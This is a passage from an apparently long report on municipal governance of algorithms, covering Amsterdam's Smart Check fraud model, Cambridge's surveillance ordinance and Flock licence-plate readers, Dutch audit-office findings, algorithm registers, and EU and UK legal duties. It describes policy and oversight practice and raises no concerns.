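| Wrongly flagged, out of those the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch nationals worse by the first two measures and Dutch nationals worse by the third. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

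A council that sets a limit also has to specify the measure. Suppose Amsterdam's council had capped one group's rate of wrong flags at 1.5 times another's. The original model would have passed on the city's measure, which gives a ratio of 1.3, but failed on the second measure, which gives 1.7.

In a trial on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for applicants, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

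The team then changed how much weight each past case had in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to those of people with a non-Western nationality and more to those of people with a Western nationality. It did the reverse for the remaining cases. This removed most of the gap between nationalities, but it widened the gap between full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often, and other people. The city hadn't looked at whether applicants had children.

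#### What the pilot found

In the spring and summer of 2023 the model scored nearly 1,600 new applications. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at picking the right ones. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others.

The city gives a more favourable account of the model. It says that Smart Check seemed to work better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias test was inconclusive. The two accounts of bias can be reconciled, because in a pilot of this size a 22% difference between men and women could partly be chance. The city could therefore measure a gap and still be unsure whether the model had caused it.

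The disagreement about performance is harder to settle because the sources differ on how the model was used. MIT Technology Review reports that a caseworker reviewed every application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse is right, the city could compare the model's performance only with that of caseworkers at other times.

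Lighthouse thinks too many people were flagged because the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction.

Project staff wanted about one more year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, refused because the city couldn't be certain it would prevent unintended discrimination. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The council never received an exact figure.

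#### Did the early checks help?

Earlier involvement almost certainly limited the harm in Amsterdam. The city ended Smart Check after a few months of live use, while Rotterdam ran its model for years and told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam's team also knew that the project would end if they couldn't correct the bias.

Certainty is a strict standard, though, and the caseworkers didn't meet it either. When the alderman stopped the pilot, applicants went back to a process that the city had found to be biased in its own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, described this as "a bit like no decision".

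The city did plan to look into the old process. In a 2024 letter to councillors, the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced a trial that would add random checks to the usual ones, which staff start when something looks suspicious. The random checks should reveal whether the usual ones single out a group unfairly. The trial would have been useful in 2019, before anyone built a model on the results of past investigations.

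A council debate in March 2022, when the residents' advice arrived, might have stopped the project before the pilot, or it might have ended in approval, since many experts were in favour. Either way, councillors could have discussed the project's purpose, which bias testing doesn't cover. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

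### A vote before the purchase

Some American cities give councillors the vote that Amsterdam's lacked, though mainly on surveillance technology. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted its Surveillance Technology Ordinance on 10 December 2018. City departments need the council's express approval to fund, acquire or use surveillance technology, according to ACLU of Massachusetts' *Cambridge passes law requiring community control police surveillance*. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that helped draft the rules, counted similar laws in twelve jurisdictions at the time.

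A department starts with an impact report, which the city manager submits to the council. According to City of Cambridge's *City Manager Submits Surveillance Technology Documents to City Council and the Public* (2019), this happens before the city seeks money for a technology, acquires it, uses it in a way the council hasn't approved, or agrees to share it or its data with an outside body. The April 2018 draft, City of Cambridge's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2018), explicitly included grants, gifts and anything the city gets without paying. A rule like that would have blocked most of the ways Denver kept its cameras.

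Residents can speak at a public council meeting before councillors vote. Under the draft, councillors had to weigh privacy against public safety and police work. In an emergency, the police could act first and report to the council within 90 days of the emergency ending.

Each March the council receives a report on every technology in use, covering costs, complaints, violations, data sharing, effectiveness and any disproportionate effect on particular communities. The draft also required councillors to meet by the end of May to discuss these reports, and to publish a list of the requests they had approved, rejected or sent back for changes.

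On paper, City of Cambridge's *Surveillance Use Policy* (2019) is close to what the earlier stages of the policy cycle call for, but it has gaps. The impact report form has five questions, about how the technology works, its purpose, where and when the city will use it, its effect on privacy, and its cost. None is about accuracy or alternatives. Effectiveness first comes up in the yearly report, after the city has paid. If councillors were dissatisfied then, the draft allowed them to recommend changes or ask the city manager for a further report, but did not mention withdrawing approval. The policy also lets the police share surveillance data with outside bodies without asking the council.

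#### Cambridge's licence-plate readers

*City Council Approves Surveillance Technologies Despite Resident Pushback*, by Josephy and Shugart, describes how the Cambridge council handled a police request, made in the autumn of 2024, for three technologies. In February 2025 the council voted 6 to 3 for 15 to 20 licence-plate readers. It also approved a device for extracting data from locked phones and referred the request for drones to a committee. Nearly 30 residents had objected, many of them worried that the federal government would get the data and use it against immigrants. The city's lawyer assured the council that the police did not volunteer information to immigration officials.

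Seven months later, councillors shared the residents' worry. In September they asked the city to reassess the readers before installing them, but the police installed them anyway. In October the council unanimously asked for them to be switched off until it had held a hearing and voted again (Cambridge Day's *Cambridge wants surveillance tech paused until company addresses fears* (2025)).

By the end of the month the city had removed all 16 readers. In late November, technicians from the supplier, Flock Safety, installed two more cameras without the city's knowledge, because nobody had cancelled an old work order. The city ended the contract over this breach of trust, according to the City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025).

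The readers still went up after the February vote, but the vote put the objections on the record before installation and gave councillors an approval of their own to reconsider when they changed their minds. The council has been more than a formality in other cases too. The ordinance originally allowed facial recognition with the council's consent, but councillors later voted 9 to 0 to ban it (The Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge City Council Bans Facial Recognition*).

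Councils elsewhere have dropped the same supplier, Flock, through ordinary contract decisions. Santa Cruz, California, voted 6 to 1 to end its contract in January 2026, after reports that outside agencies had searched the city's data on behalf of federal law enforcement (Santa Cruz Local's *Santa Cruz leaders vote to terminate contract with Flock* (2026)). EFF, a digital rights campaign group, lists several other places that cancelled, including Oak Park, Illinois, where an audit had found that Flock lacked safeguards.

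In August 2026, the city council in New Bedford, Massachusetts, wanted the city's Flock cameras taken down but might not succeed, according to GBH's *New Bedford City Council wants Flock cameras taken down* (2026). The council's main option was to pass a ban, while the mayor's office supported new police rules instead.

Cambridge's quick removal could easily owe as much to its form of government as to its ordinance. Cambridge has a city manager, who answers to the council, while New Bedford and Denver have elected mayors.

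#### Algorithms that nobody recognises

Surveillance laws cover only some data-driven and automated systems. Cambridge's draft included predictive policing software but exempted information that people provide voluntarily to receive city services. It also excluded databases that hold no surveillance data. A risk score built from benefit applications, like Smart Check, would probably never have reached the council under those rules.

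Even when a law covers a system, staff may not realise that it contains an algorithm. *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019) examined Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance and the rules in five other cities. It found notable cases in which government employees did not identify a regulated technology as relying on algorithms or machine learning. The council could then debate cameras and data storage at length without anyone mentioning how often the software was wrong. Young and colleagues recommend that laws distinguish more clearly between types of system, and that risk assessments identify the algorithmic parts.

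### Justify first, then approve

Ben Green, an American researcher, proposed a broader rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green doubts that people reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, so he thinks an agency should not defend a system merely by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision.

Under the proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public and a democratically accountable body would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

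For Smart Check, the first step would have required the city to show that scoring every applicant was proportionate when about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city would also have needed evidence that its three employees would notice a wrong flag. It had written instructions and planned training against relying too much on the model, but these precautions don't show that staff would overrule it when they should. The council would then have voted before the pilot.

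The proposal would fill the main gap in Cambridge's form, because councillors would see evidence before they decided. But an agency often can't show how staff will respond to a tool until they have tried it. Councils would probably have to allow small trials that don't affect residents, like Amsterdam's first test, and hold the main vote before the tool is used on live cases.

### New York City's lists

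New York began with a law that AI Now Institute's *Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes as the first general algorithmic-accountability legislation in the United States. The law led to the 2018 task force, whose members couldn't agree on what an automated decision system was. The task force reported in November 2019, and the mayor created a post to coordinate policy on algorithms.

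Critics had hoped for more, and one quoted in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) feared other cities would conclude that they didn't "need to do anything". Portland, Oregon, was following New York, among others. It had passed a resolution calling for evaluation of automated decision systems but had no inventory of its own.

Two later laws are more concrete. Local Law 35 of 2022 requires city agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they have used in decisions that materially affect the public. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed a bias audit before using AI to screen staff.

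Neither law gives the council a vote before an agency starts using a tool. Councillors can learn from a yearly list that a system exists, which is more than many Dutch and English councillors know. But the list arrives after the agency has started using the system, so it could not have delayed the business chatbot.

### Filter or formality?

Supporters of early approval can point to its effects before a vote as well as to the vote itself. A department that has to explain a system in public may improve the plan or drop it. In Amsterdam, age was removed from the model on residents' advice, even though officials rejected the main recommendation. Smart Check's developers also had a strong reason to look for bias, because they knew somebody would stop the project if there was too much.

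One argument against earlier involvement is that approval becomes paperwork. Amsterdam had an impact assessment, a data protection assessment, an ethical guide and a consultancy's endorsement. According to the register entry, the model treated almost all sensitive groups more equally than staff did, but the pilot suggested new disparities that disadvantaged women and Dutch nationals. IJmker worried that the many protocols had hidden political questions, such as when profiling is justified. Cambridge's councillors also had a complete report and a lawyer's assurance when they approved the readers, but eight months later they wanted them switched off.

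Approval can also delay useful technology. Cambridge's police commissioner blamed a lack of technology for the failure to bring charges in several recent homicides, and said the police were still waiting for analysis of a phone from a killing the year before. The police could use a device for opening phones only through the state until the council approved their own. The council took a few months over the request, which seems reasonable for a tool that opens people's phones, though a family waiting for an arrest might well disagree. The same delay would be hard to justify for pothole detection.

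The cases fit the first view better when the people in charge had test results and the power to act on them, as Groot Wassink did. Cambridge's council got to vote in February 2025 but had no test results, and it changed its mind because of the political situation rather than anything the readers had done in Cambridge. This pattern comes from a handful of well-documented cases, most of which journalists and campaigners chose because something had gone wrong.

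### What a fair comparison would require

To learn whether earlier involvement changes the outcome, researchers would have to follow proposals from the moment a department first has the idea, because approval rates alone are nearly useless. A council that approves 19 of 20 requests may be approving them without scrutiny, or departments may have dropped another ten ideas because they couldn't justify them. To find out which, researchers would have to ask departments what they dropped and count the requests that changed before the vote.

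Some of the data should be public. Cambridge's draft includes a yearly list, and Boston's council has had to publish a review of the city's surveillance technology by 31 May each year since 2024, according to the City of Boston's *Boston's Use of Surveillance Technology*. Researchers could at least use such reports to count approvals, refusals and amendments.

The comparison also needs cities without an approval rule. Cities that adopt one are probably already more suspicious of surveillance, so they might refuse more technology even without the rule. Because cities passed their ordinances in different years, researchers could compare how each city changed afterwards with how similar cities changed over the same period. They would need to match cities that have managers with others that do, for the reason New Bedford illustrates.

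The number of cancelled projects is a poor measure of success. A study should record how many residents a system wrongly flagged, how many it helped, what it cost and how long people waited for it, and compare these results with those of the routine it replaced. For example, the gain from stopping Smart Check in Amsterdam looks clear if only the system's bias is counted, but is much less certain if the caseworkers' bias is included.

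A large city could run an experiment by sending half of its medium-risk proposals, chosen at random, to a full council debate and the other half to the portfolio holder with a short notice to councillors, then comparing the results after two years. Few people would accept random assignment for welfare fraud scores, but it would be easier to defend for chatbots or transcription.

A study's findings also depend on the years it covers. Fear of federal immigration enforcement drove decisions about licence-plate readers in Cambridge and Santa Cruz, so the same councils could look far more compliant in a study that ended in 2024 than in one that ended in 2026.

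## Who answers for a system once it is in use?

A council can approve a system carefully and still lose track of how it is performing within a year. Staff change their routines, suppliers update their models, and the people who negotiated the conditions move to other jobs. The council needs someone to notice when the results get worse and someone with enough authority to act.

### Dividing the work

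Suppose the debt tool from the earlier example has passed its pilot, and counsellors phone 50 households from its list each month. Usually about 20 accept help. In October only 12 do, because an energy company has changed how it reports arrears, and the model now picks out people who were only a few days late paying.

| Who | What they answer for | What they do in October |
|---|---|---|
| Head of debt services | How staff use the scores, and what happens to residents | Spots the fall in the monthly figures and sends counsellors back to the landlords' list |
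| Department that maintains the system | Whether the software and data still work as agreed | Traces the fault to the energy data and has the supplier correct it |
| Chief executive | A complete inventory, a named owner for each system and a route for bad news | Checks whether other systems use the same data |
| Alderman for debt policy | The whole system, in public | Tells the council what went wrong and how many people got a needless call |
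| Council | Checking the executive, and the limits it sets | Asks why the fault took a month to find, and decides whether to tighten the conditions |

Jonk and Iren's interviewees favoured a similar split between the service manager and the people who build and maintain the software. The split was not always clear in Amsterdam, where some developers were answering residents' emails about their systems, although the department that used the system should have done so. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) report this in *Contestable Camera Cars*, for which they interviewed 17 of the city's civil servants between May and September 2022, after showing them a two-minute film about an imaginary car that detects rubbish and lets residents dispute its results. One interviewee called department heads and project leaders the "first line of defense" when something goes wrong, so they need to understand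 the system themselves.

Outsourcing changes how much control a city has, but not who is responsible. Interviewees said Amsterdam has to answer for carrying out the law whether it buys a service, subsidises an outside body to carry out a policy, or builds a system itself. Purchasing managers who thought they were buying a service sometimes forgot this and didn't set conditions on the technology the supplier used.

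When a decision passes from one person to another, responsibility for it also has to pass. Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI shifts discretion between levels of an organisation and may leave responsibility scattered among them. For example, if a debt counsellor who used to decide whom to phone now works through a list, whoever sets the order of the list has taken over part of the counsellor's job. The argument is conceptual, but a chief executive can use it by asking, for each system, who used to make the decision and who makes it now.

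### Why a caseworker's final say is not enough

Authorities often answer worries about a risk score by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision. The London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which works with the capital's local authorities, has noticed a trend of naming a particular officer as the "human in the loop". LOTI's *Humans in the Loop*, which announced a research project on the practice in March 2025, says nobody really knows how well this kind of oversight reduces the risks.

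Green, whose proposal for advance approval was discussed earlier, is more pessimistic. He reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight guidance documents and ten documents about two controversial American risk tools. Some policies restrict decisions that software makes alone, while others require "meaningful" human review. Green compared these requirements with research on how people work with algorithms, and concluded that the great majority of studies suggest people can't reliably provide this oversight. He argues that the policies make matters worse, because they give agencies a reason to adopt faulty tools and let agencies and suppliers shift blame to front-line staff.

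Documents from Amsterdam's welfare case show how hard it is to prevent this problem through design. The Smart Check team expected caseworkers to read an application less carefully if it had a low score, so it showed them only a yes or no and the factors behind it. *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a study for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, reports that the city's own evaluation found that these factors did not guide caseworkers in their investigations. The study also warns that staff may be less critical when checking cases that an algorithm doesn't flag, even when something looks wrong.

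Staff can also depart from a recommendation in ways their leaders never intended. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between two kinds of decision-maker. A *strategic decision-maker*, such as a politician or director, chooses the algorithm and the social goals it should serve. A *practical decision-maker*, such as a caseworker, sees the recommendation for one person and decides what to do. If practical decision-makers may do whatever they like, the strategic decision-maker has no control over the result.

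Limits on discretion don't entirely solve this, as an invented example shows. A job centre has 100 places on training courses and two models for choosing who gets them. With model A, the course raises the chance of finding work by 90 percentage points for ten of the people chosen and by 10 points for the other 90. With model B, it raises the chance by 16 points for all 100. If staff follow the recommendations exactly, A leads to 18 extra jobs and B to 16, so a director who looks only at the models will choose A.

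Now suppose staff may overrule ten recommendations in every hundred. At worst, they reject the ten people who would gain most and give the places to people who would gain nothing. Algorithm A then leads to 9 extra jobs and algorithm B to about 14. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that a leader who ignores staff discretion can choose the wrong algorithm even when that discretion is limited. A cautious leader can work out the worst result staff could produce with each algorithm and choose the algorithm whose worst result is best.

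Most caseworkers mean well, and they may have information the model lacks, for example that a jobseeker has just found childcare. But they also need to know what their leaders want. If the aim is to help people who have been out of work for years, a caseworker who picks those likely to find a job soonest will undermine it without realising. Staff in separate offices also can't see the overall pattern of decisions, so someone above them has to monitor it.

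A caseworker should answer for handling a case properly with the time and information available, and leaders should answer for whether proper handling was possible. In the invented municipality with 10,000 benefit recipients, spending ten minutes on each of the 1,000 flagged cases takes about 167 hours, roughly a month's work for one person. Spending 45 minutes on each takes 750 hours, or nearly five months. A director who provides one month of staff time has decided that each check will last about ten minutes, even if the working instructions require a more thorough one.

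LOTI's list of things that could make oversight impossible includes lack of time, poor skills, financial pressure, performance targets and too little information about how the software reached its result. LOTI also doubts that front-line staff should be legally liable when a check fails. Managers could test how well staff check the model's results by adding to their caseload 40 old cases that the model is known to have flagged wrongly. If staff clear only ten of them, the alderman should stop telling the council that staff catch the model's mistakes.

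Human involvement still has value. LOTI points out that residents may prefer to deal with a person, that officers learn about their area by talking to people, and that a person can be held to account in a way that a language model can't. Green also doesn't want to leave decisions to software alone.

### What local audit offices found

In 2024, the audit office in the Dutch city of Enschede had the consultancy PBLQ investigate the city's algorithms. The city had no overview of them when the work began. Rekenkamer Enschede's *Siri, ChatGPT en hun collega's*, published in January 2025, reports that the researchers and city staff listed 70 that affected services. Only four were data-driven, meaning they used machine learning. Of the 70, 45 provided information, 11 gave advice and seven made decisions without a person, though some of those decisions were minor. For instance, speech recognition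 software decides which department gets a resident's phone call.

The city rated two of the 70 as high-risk: one that directs enforcement in public spaces and one that helps find people with debts. It had not entered either one in the national algorithm register, where its only entry was a program that suggests which personal details to black out in documents.

Rekenkamer Enschede suspected that more than two systems should have been rated high-risk. The city had rated some systems, including ones used in recruitment and public services, lower than the EU's AI Act seemed to require. A high-risk rating brings stricter legal duties, so an organisation has a reason to avoid one.

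Few people outside a small group around the chief information officer knew much about the subject, and managers and politicians did not discuss it enough. Councillors told the researchers that their debates hardly ever covered the role of algorithms. The audit office advised them to ask the executive for regular conversations, information sessions and written updates, without waiting for a formal proposal. It also wanted the induction programme for new councillors to cover the subject.

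IJsselstein, a small municipality near Utrecht, had a more specific reason for an audit. In 2022 there was an outcry over WIL, a joint body that handles benefits for several municipalities. WIL used a scoring matrix to estimate how likely benefit applicants were to break the rules, and applicants with low scores could follow a shorter procedure, much as in Cherwell. WIL stopped using the matrix in June 2022 because nobody was validating it any more.

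According to Rekenkamer IJsselstein's *Algoritmen in IJsselstein* (2024), researchers from the consultancy Dialogic doubted that staff would recognise an algorithm if simply asked about it, so they collected 92 examples from the registers of other public bodies. Municipal staff helped them select the 60 that could apply locally. Four teams, and the officials who deal with three joint bodies, then said whether they used anything similar.

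The researchers found four algorithms in use, which controlled traffic lights, identified people in arrears, ranked companies for energy inspections and decided which member of a household received a tax bill. All four followed rules written by people. Staff could still be wrong about their own systems. One team reported that its traffic lights were connected to an outside network, but the researchers found that they weren't.

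The counts of four algorithms in IJsselstein and 70 in Enschede are a poor guide to which place uses more. Enschede counted any algorithm that affected services but left out joint bodies, while IJsselstein included three joint bodies but concentrated on systems made specifically for local use.

The IJsselstein audit found that staff used the four systems thoughtfully and that the risks seemed limited. But in the three cases that the researchers studied closely, nobody had planned at the start how to find out whether the algorithm worked better than the old method. Data came from housing associations, energy companies and others, so each organisation could look after its own part while nobody answered for the whole. The municipality also knew little about what the joint bodies were doing.

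Rekenkamer IJsselstein, the municipality's audit office, advised the council to decide what it wanted from algorithms and have the executive draw up rules that also covered joint bodies and suppliers. It also recommended that the executive register the algorithms and report on them to the council every year. The executive accepted the findings but called the municipality a "late follower" in IT, and preferred to follow national developments rather than hurry to write its own policy. The audit office replied that staff needed local rules to know what they could do and what to watch for. A small municipality can reasonably wait before buying new technology, but waiting doesn't help with systems its partners already use.

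Groningen's audit office decided against a full investigation after university students had carried out an exploratory study and the office had done some preliminary work of its own. European, national and local measures to encourage responsible use were already under way, so the office did not think the time was right, according to its letter to the council, Rekenkamer Groningen's *Relevante trends governance algoritmen n.a.v. verkenning* (2024). Groningen already had an independent ethics committee, set up at the council's request and in place since July 2023, and an algorithm register, in place since December 2023. The audit office planned to contact the committee and reconsider an investigation later.

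An audit office with a small budget has to choose its subjects, and Groningen was doing more than many cities. Still, an audit could have checked whether the city's register was complete and whether the committee's advice changed what staff did.

### Registers, reports, questions and inquiries

The simplest way for councillors to keep watch between audits is to look at the register of algorithms. The Netherlands launched a national register in December 2022, in which public bodies describe their algorithms and what they use them for. By 4 September 2025 it had 1,074 entries, 662 of them from municipalities. Registration was voluntary, and the ten largest cities varied widely in how many algorithms they had registered. Amsterdam had 66 entries, Utrecht 41, Rotterdam 18 and Eindhoven two, while Breda and Nijmegen had none.

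Breda's zero was misleading. Bagchi cites a 2024 investigation by the news site Follow the Money, which found that the city had combined data on a large scale to look for fraud and crime in poor neighbourhoods. The work had no legal basis and led to intrusive home visits, and the city had ignored its data protection officer's advice.

To see what else was missing from the register, Bagchi used freedom of information law to ask all ten cities for their impact assessments of fraud detection and risk profiling in social services and enforcement. Only Nijmegen published its documents within the legal period. Almere and Eindhoven said they had no such algorithms, Tilburg had no assessments, and the replies from Breda, The Hague and Rotterdam came too late or not at all. That left documents on 11 algorithms from four cities. Seven were meant to detect rule-breaking and four to help people, for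 example by matching jobseekers with vacancies. People made the decisions in all 11 cases, though Bagchi doubts that their involvement was always meaningful.

The study was designed to find the most intrusive uses, so its 7-to-4 split cannot be generalised to all municipal algorithms. A campaign group, not a court, also made most of its judgements about missing legal grounds. The study advises municipalities to publish impact assessments without waiting for a request, test regularly whether an algorithm is worth its costs, and involve the responsible alderman. Councillors could demand the same steps.

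A **yearly report** can show how a system performs, which a register usually can't. Groningen evaluates its algorithm for checking benefit recipients' assets every year. In one evaluation, 24% of the cases in which the city changed, paused or stopped a benefit came from the algorithm. The city can weigh those cases against the number of people it investigated without finding a problem. But the executive usually writes the report and chooses its figures. A fault that starts in February may also go unreported until the following year, so serious problems need a separate route to the council.

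**Written questions** are quicker. Dutch councillors have a legal right to put them to the executive, and the answers go on the record. The wording matters, as Bagchi's correspondence shows. Almere first replied that it used no high-risk algorithms as defined by the AI Act, which left open whether it used others for profiling. A follow-up question established that it used none for profiling. Eindhoven at first called the request too large, then said a month later that it had no such algorithms.

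A councillor will learn more by asking "Which software ranks or selects residents, and who supplies it?" than by asking about "high-risk AI". Comparing the answer with the municipality's list of software contracts also helps. Even an honest answer can leave out systems the executive doesn't know about, particularly those run by a joint body.

An **inquiry** is the strongest of these tools. A Dutch council can set up a committee that can demand documents from aldermen, officials and former officials and hear them under oath. An English scrutiny committee can require cabinet members and officers to attend and make the cabinet respond to its report within two months. Neither committee can force a private supplier to appear, so the contract should oblige the supplier to cooperate. Inquiries also take months and usually begin after the damage is done. Amsterdam's civil servants similarly complained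 that many of the bodies overseeing the city's algorithms respond to incidents and can't investigate on their own initiative.

### Rules that outlast an election

Software can keep applying a political choice after the politicians who made it have left. Alfrink and colleagues describe how an elected council's preferences become business rules, which developers then turn into code. A new government changes the policy, but Amsterdam had no routine for updating the rules and software to match.

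When an Amsterdam camera car scans a parked vehicle, the driver has five minutes to pay. If a new council majority promised ten, the software would keep using five until somebody changed the setting. Drivers would quickly notice and complain. But if a new council lowered the acceptable gap between groups in a fraud score, residents would have no way of knowing that the model still used the old limit.

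Contracts can lengthen the delay. Amsterdam's tenders usually ran for three years, and when the city wanted to add a requirement, such as more transparency, it sometimes had to wait for the next tender. A council elected for four years could spend most of its term under its predecessor's rules. In one project, the city decided what to outsource mainly based on how often it expected legal changes to require updates. It could also consider how often changes of political majority would require them, and keep the rules most likely to change in-house.

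The finding comes from interviews in one city, and Alfrink and colleagues don't count how many systems had outdated rules. Ten of the 17 interviewees worked in innovation and research, so they may have known less about older systems in daily use. Still, the problem takes little work to prevent. After each election, the chief executive could give the new aldermen a list of the political choices built into each important system, such as who gets priority and which errors are acceptable. The aldermen may well keep most of these choices, since frequent changes can confuse residents and introduce faults. Dutch voters elected new councils in March 2026, so many municipalities could draw up such a list now.

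### Legal duties and dates

The main rules for a local government depend on whether it is in the EU or the United Kingdom. The amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 sets the dates for high-risk AI, as The National Law Review reported that month.

| Rule | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Articles 22 and 35 | Limit fully automated decisions, and assess high-risk uses of personal data beforehand | May 2018 |
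| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | Provide safeguards when software makes a significant decision | February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | AI literacy | 2 February 2025, amended July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 27 | Human oversight and a rights assessment for high-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

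**AI literacy.** As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act required organisations that use AI to take measures to ensure their staff understood it well enough. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments to encourage AI literacy. An authority should therefore check its training plans against the amended text rather than older guidance. Staff who oversee high-risk systems will need training in any case.

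The listed high-risk uses include deciding who is entitled to essential public benefits and services, and whether to reduce or reclaim them. A benefit fraud score would probably be covered, but it is less clear whether the debt tool would be. If a system on the list profiles people, it counts as high-risk even when a caseworker makes the final decision. The authority must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system works, and tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them.

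Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a listed high-risk system. The assessment must cover who could be harmed, how human oversight will work, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. The Act doesn't require a council to approve the assessment, so councillors who want a vote will have to arrange one themselves. The Act as adopted gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems they already use when the duties begin.

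Article 22 of the EU's GDPR generally gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, for example where a law authorises the decision and protects the person. Having a caseworker sign off the decision may not be enough to avoid the rule. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same argument could apply to a municipality whose staff nearly always follow a risk score.

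Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out a data protection assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to be high-risk, and to ask its data protection officer for advice. Bagchi often couldn't tell from the documents what that advice had been, and in some cases whether anyone had asked for it. A councillor should read the advice itself before approving a system, because the project team's summary may leave out objections.

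The bill that LOTI discussed became UK law in June 2025 as the Data (Use and Access) Act. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and in judging this an authority must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act allows more of these decisions than before, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The authority must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.

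Some systems will fall outside the AI Act because its definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. That probably excludes most of the 70 algorithms in Enschede and all four in IJsselstein. It may also exclude a tool like WIL's matrix, which helped decide which benefit applicants faced the full procedure. Data protection law still applies to such a tool, but an authority that relies on the AI Act to identify which systems need a responsible alderman could easily overlook it.
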